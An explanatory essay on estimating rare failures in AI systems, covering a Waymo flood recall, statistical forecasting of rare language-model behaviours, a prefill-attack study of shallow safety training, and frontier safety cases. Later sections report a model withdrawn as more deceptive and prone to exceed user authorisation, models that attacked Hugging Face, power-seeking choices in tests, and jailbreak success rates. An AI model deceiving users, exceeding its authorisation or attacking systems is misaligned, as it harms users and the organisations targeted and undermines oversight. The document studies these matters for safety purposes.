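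Data augmentation would make the count unreliable. If engineers added nine altered copies of each record, every kind would appear at least ten times and the estimate would fall from 1.2% to zero, even though conditions on the road had not changed. SMIRK's scripts would have a similar effect, because they generate hundreds of scenarios for every figure. The estimate should be based on the original records, collected as they occurred.

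Even a correct estimate of 1.2% is not a probability of harm, since the system may handle most new kinds safely, perhaps partly because augmentation or another regulariser helped it to generalise. If it fails in one in ten encounters with new kinds, they would cause a failure in about 0.12% of all encounters. Nobody can measure that failure rate on kinds that haven't appeared yet, so engineers can only estimate it from kinds they deliberately left out of training, as Borg and colleagues did with the child and the road worker.

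### A robotaxi in a flood

In April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. The water swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later (WPXI, *Recall alert*, 2026). Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to the recall report of the NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026).

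According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), the regulator noted that the software could recognise the hazard and slow the car, but still let it drive on into the water. Recognising an unusual input was apparently not the main problem, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs might have made no difference. The car also needed a safe response, and because it was empty, it could not leave the decision to a driver as SMIRK can.

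Flooded roads are also foreseeable, and sixteen days earlier crews had pulled another of Waymo's empty cars from high water in the same city, as WPXI reports. After that, a flooded road would no longer have counted as a new kind of encounter in a Good-Turing estimate. The estimate covers only kinds that nobody has recorded, so it leaves out hazards that the developers have seen but not yet fixed. Under ISO 21448, those are known hazardous scenarios.

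The company's overall record could not have revealed the problem either. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provides more than half a million trips a week, so two flooded cars would give a tiny failure rate across all trips. The relevant rate is the one on flooded roads, and the published figures don't include how many of those its cars encountered. None of the three reports attributes the failure to a training method, so the case is not evidence for or against any regulariser.

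While it worked on a permanent fix, Waymo restricted its service during heavy rain and kept cars away from areas where flash floods might occur. Burton lists such limits as a possible safety measure. They reduce a car's exposure to floods without changing what the software does on a flooded road, so they protect only against floods that Waymo can predict in time.

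## Deployed language models: estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Language models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Developers typically test a model on only hundreds or thousands of queries before release, so a failure too rare to appear in their tests may still happen often in use.

Suppose developers run 10,000 independent test conversations and see no dangerous reply. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion similar conversations. If the true rate were one in a million, they would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures in the test, yet a billion conversations would contain about 1,000. Confirming a rate as low as one in a billion by testing alone is as impractical as it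 was for the most severe aircraft failures. Failures this rare would hardly change average loss, the main measure in the pretraining experiments.

### The chance that a query produces a failure

The network in the aircraft example always gives the same answer to the same image. A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates, so a query that got a safe reply once may get a dangerous one when it is repeated. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

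Developers can learn more from a language model's token probabilities than from a single reply. The probability of a particular reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Developers can therefore calculate it with one run of the model, without waiting for the reply to occur, even if the probability is one in a trillion.

If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

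1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Jones and colleagues call the probability of at least one failure across a set of queries the aggregate risk. For a million queries, each with an elicitation probability of one in a million, it is 63%. They also forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

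### Extending the line to more queries

To forecast these quantities for more queries than anyone has tested, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a flood that occurs once in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three forms that the theory allows. If ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

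ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. Along this line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same fraction.

Suppose that, among 1,000 test queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The fraction is then two-thirds, and the forecast continues like this:

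| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least | −ln p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.22% | 6.1 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.1 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 2.7 | Forecast |

If the line is extended further, about one query in 2.4 billion would produce the behaviour more than half the time. But this figure depends heavily on the measurements. If the second measured value were one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the estimated frequency of such queries would be about 700 times lower. Fitting the line to ten scores instead of two makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

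### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, used these requests to test two of the company's Claude models and the version of each from before safety training. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the requests and compared those forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. For aggregate risk, they reused requests to simulate up to 500,000 queries.

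In a second experiment, they gave a Claude model different standing instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant, and measured how often it chose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

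| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 requests, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour frequency, unwanted actions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The extreme-value method was clearly better than the bell curve, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of roughly 3,000 or more. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so its errors were more often on the cautious side.

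The forecasting method did better in a smaller test closer to real use. Jones and colleagues had the model write many replies to each query and counted those containing a keyword for the dangerous information. Forecasts of worst-query risk were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

The largest of these forecasts extended about three powers of ten beyond the test. A forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion would have to extend six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but nobody has checked it over that range.

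### Estimating the probability of a rare output

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates much smaller probabilities in a much more artificial setting. Wu and Hilton used models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a model would rank a given token as the most likely to come next. The inputs were random strings, such as English words in random order, drawn from eight distributions they had specified exactly.

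For each model and input distribution, the researchers ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to estimate the true probability of each output token, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The "true" probabilities of the rarest tokens are uncertain too, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

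The most successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution q that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change:

P(rare output) = E_q[1(x) · p(x)/q(x)]

Here p(x) is the original probability of input x, 1(x) is 1 if the input produces the rare output and 0 otherwise, and E_q is the average over inputs drawn from q. Suppose one in ten inputs drawn from q produces the output, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times as likely under q as under p. The estimate is then 0.1 ÷ 100,000, or one in a million. If the search finds no such input, the estimate is zero, whatever the true probability is.

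Wu and Hilton's other approach can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an example of it. It splits the internal activations from each run (the numbers the model computes just before choosing a token) into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs the first part from each run with the second part from every run. The 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the rare output. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. It was less accurate than importance sampling in these experiments.

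Many of the methods returned estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust all the estimates before scoring them. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that developers wouldn't know these probabilities for a real model. They propose a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently. They also propose a method that splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion could be split into nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten.

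Parulekar and Liu compared their method with the older one that combines activations, again on small models. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, their method was better on two of the three models and about level on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could be better because it tended to overestimate. Developers therefore have to decide how much worse an underestimate is before choosing a method.

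Models could also be trained to lower the estimated probability of failure. Wu and Hilton point out that with importance sampling this amounts to adversarial training, because the method has to find inputs that cause the failure. The activation method might reduce failures even when nobody can find an input that causes them.

### What the estimates assume about queries

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Wu and Hilton assume that someone can write the distribution down, and in their experiments every token in an input is independent of the others. Neither method estimates how the distribution will change once the public has the model. Jones and colleagues mention that it might change because people who want harmful answers adapt their requests to the model and because customers find new uses for it.

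A rare kind of query can make a forecast wrong even if the distribution of queries stays the same. Suppose one query in 100,000 is in a language neglected in safety training, and half of those queries get a dangerous reply. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 99% chance of including none of them, so the fitted line would usually describe only the other queries. In a billion queries, those in the neglected language would get about 5,000 dangerous replies. The Good-Turing estimate from the previous section could suggest that the test had missed some kinds of query, but not how the model would respond to them.

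Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure probability under a distribution wide enough to include any input the model might meet. If this wide distribution gives every input at least c times its probability in use, then

P(failure in use) ≤ P(failure under the wide distribution) / c

However, c may be extremely small. One of Wu and Hilton's models has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. If the wide distribution chose each token uniformly at random, any particular 20-token prompt would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. The estimated failure probability would have to be even smaller to be useful for judging failures in ordinary use.

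### Data augmentation in safety training

After pretraining, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that this training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful replies to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Learning to produce a few opening words is therefore a shortcut to passing the test, as recognising the background was for the bird classifiers.

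The safety-trained model gave no harmful replies in that test, but the test didn't show whether the model would stop if a reply had already started out harmful. People seldom write examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then stops, so ordinary safety training leaves them out.

Qi and colleagues created such examples by data augmentation. Each has a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful reply h, and a refusal r as the correct continuation. Half the time k was zero, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They trained the model further by minimising

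0.2 · E[−log P(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + 0.8 · E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

The second term pairs harmless requests x′ with the model's own earlier answers y′ to keep the model useful. As with a cropped photograph, the input changes but the correct answer stays the same. The researchers used only 256 safety examples.

They then tested how often the model gave harmful replies in three situations. In the first, the reply had already begun harmfully, as in the augmented examples. In the other two, they used published types of attack that the augmentation did not imitate directly, and tested each on two sets of requests.

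| Test | Before augmentation | After augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 tokens of a harmful reply | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| After 40 tokens of a harmful reply | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| First attack, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| First attack, other requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Second attack, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Second attack, other requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The augmentation made both attacks less successful, so the model learned more than how to handle its training examples. But the improvement varied greatly, and the first attack still succeeded almost one time in five. The model did slightly worse on ordinary requests, where its win rate against an older model, as scored by a judge, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. These tests measure failure rates of a few per cent, so they can't show whether the rate in ordinary use is one in a million or one in a billion.

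Qi and colleagues also tested a regulariser for later fine-tuning. It limits how far training can move the model's predictions from those of the safety-trained version, with the tightest limits on the first five tokens. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, a harmless task, raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the regulariser, the rate was 3.2%, and the summarising score was 50.1 instead of 51.7. A Gemma model lost almost no safety when fine-tuned on the same task, and the regulariser didn't help it. Someone who looked only at the summarising score would have preferred the version without the regulariser.

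Later work suggests that a model's internal activations may indicate that a reply is harmful even when the model does not stop writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined these activations every 25 tokens in replies of up to 500 tokens. When researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the activations at that marker separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation became clearer as replies grew longer. A monitor could use this signal to stop a harmful reply that safety training had failed to prevent.

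Longer tasks also raise the chance of a rare failure. If a model takes 1,000 actions to complete a task, and each has an independent one in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, about 1% of tasks will include a dangerous action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of a long-running model, during limited internal use, that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It says that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model behave more safely in use. This is encouraging, but it's the company's own account, and the new tests came from failures that had already happened.

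Newer models don't always behave more safely than older ones. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. Developers therefore can't assume that a failure rate measured on one version will hold for the next.

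### Residual risk in safety cases for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, which allows some residual risk.

Developers can sometimes avoid estimating a failure rate by showing that the model is incapable of the harm. The UK's AI Security Institute used this reasoning when it wrote that models of the time couldn't cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were sufficient evidence. But once a model has the dangerous capability, the developer needs evidence about how often the model will use it and whether the safeguards will work.

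Feakins and colleagues argue that too many proposed safety cases rely on the developer finding no problem just before release. They write that an aircraft is considered safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Their safety case for a language model would also cover decisions about training methods, the organisation that makes those decisions, and monitoring until the model is withdrawn. They also criticise a published example that bases a claim of "no risk" of novel cyberattacks directly on test results, without arguing why the results support the claim.

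Their objection is well founded, because a model that passes 10,000 tests can still fail many times in use. But design evidence for aircraft is convincing partly because engineers understand how a stronger part reduces the chance of a fracture. Nobody can yet calculate how much training on augmented refusals reduces the chance of a one-in-a-million failure, so a record of good training decisions supports a safety case but can't replace that calculation.

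OpenAI has moved towards safety cases since its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

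OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes checks of training data for tasks that reward cheating, and a monitor that can pause a training run automatically. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, so they don't address the billion conversations after release.

OpenAI resumed this training on 1 October after adding safeguards, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The article also reports that the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. By November, the company was describing safety cases as part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, with a review at each stage from training to public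 release to check whether the combined protections are sufficient.

As with the backup network in the aircraft, extra layers of protection reduce risk much less if they tend to fail on the same cases. A safety case therefore needs evidence about joint failures.

### Should developers put a number on the remaining risk?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability once the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A group of OpenAI leaders advises on the safeguards, management decides, and a board committee provides oversight. The framework makes clear who accepts the risk, but outsiders can't tell whether "sufficiently minimized" means one expected failure a year or a thousand.

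A numerical estimate of the failure rate could be checked and would show the effect of scale. A failure rate of one in a million might be acceptable for 10,000 conversations but not for a billion. Two developers who disagree about a safeguard could compare how much each expects it to lower the rate. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues are also useful because later data can prove them wrong.

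Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objects that companies have set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. She also points to limits of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures, and to catastrophes that might arise indirectly or from several models together. A failure rate per conversation would not include such catastrophes. Numerical estimates can also seem more precise than they are. If forecasts are often wrong by a factor of 50, "one in a million" might mean anything from one in 20,000 to one in 50 million.

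Leaving out the number doesn't remove these uncertainties, since "sufficiently minimized" depends on the same evidence. A worse danger is that developers will choose the assumptions that produce an acceptable figure. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* similarly objects that asking people to argue for safety, as safety cases in general do, encourages motivated reasoning. Independent reviewers could reduce this danger if they had access to the data and could change the assumptions.

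Numerical estimates of rare failures are best justified when developers can define the failure, sample queries from actual use and check the forecast later. Developers should then report the range of uncertainty, the source of the queries and how far the forecast extends beyond the test. They cannot sample attacks that nobody has invented yet, so any estimated rate for those would mostly reflect someone's judgement, and developers should present it that way in the safety case.

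Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release. Developers could track the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and restrict the model if it approached a limit set in advance. This would reduce the problem of distribution shift, because the queries would come from current use. However, it would work only for behaviours the developers had thought to measure.
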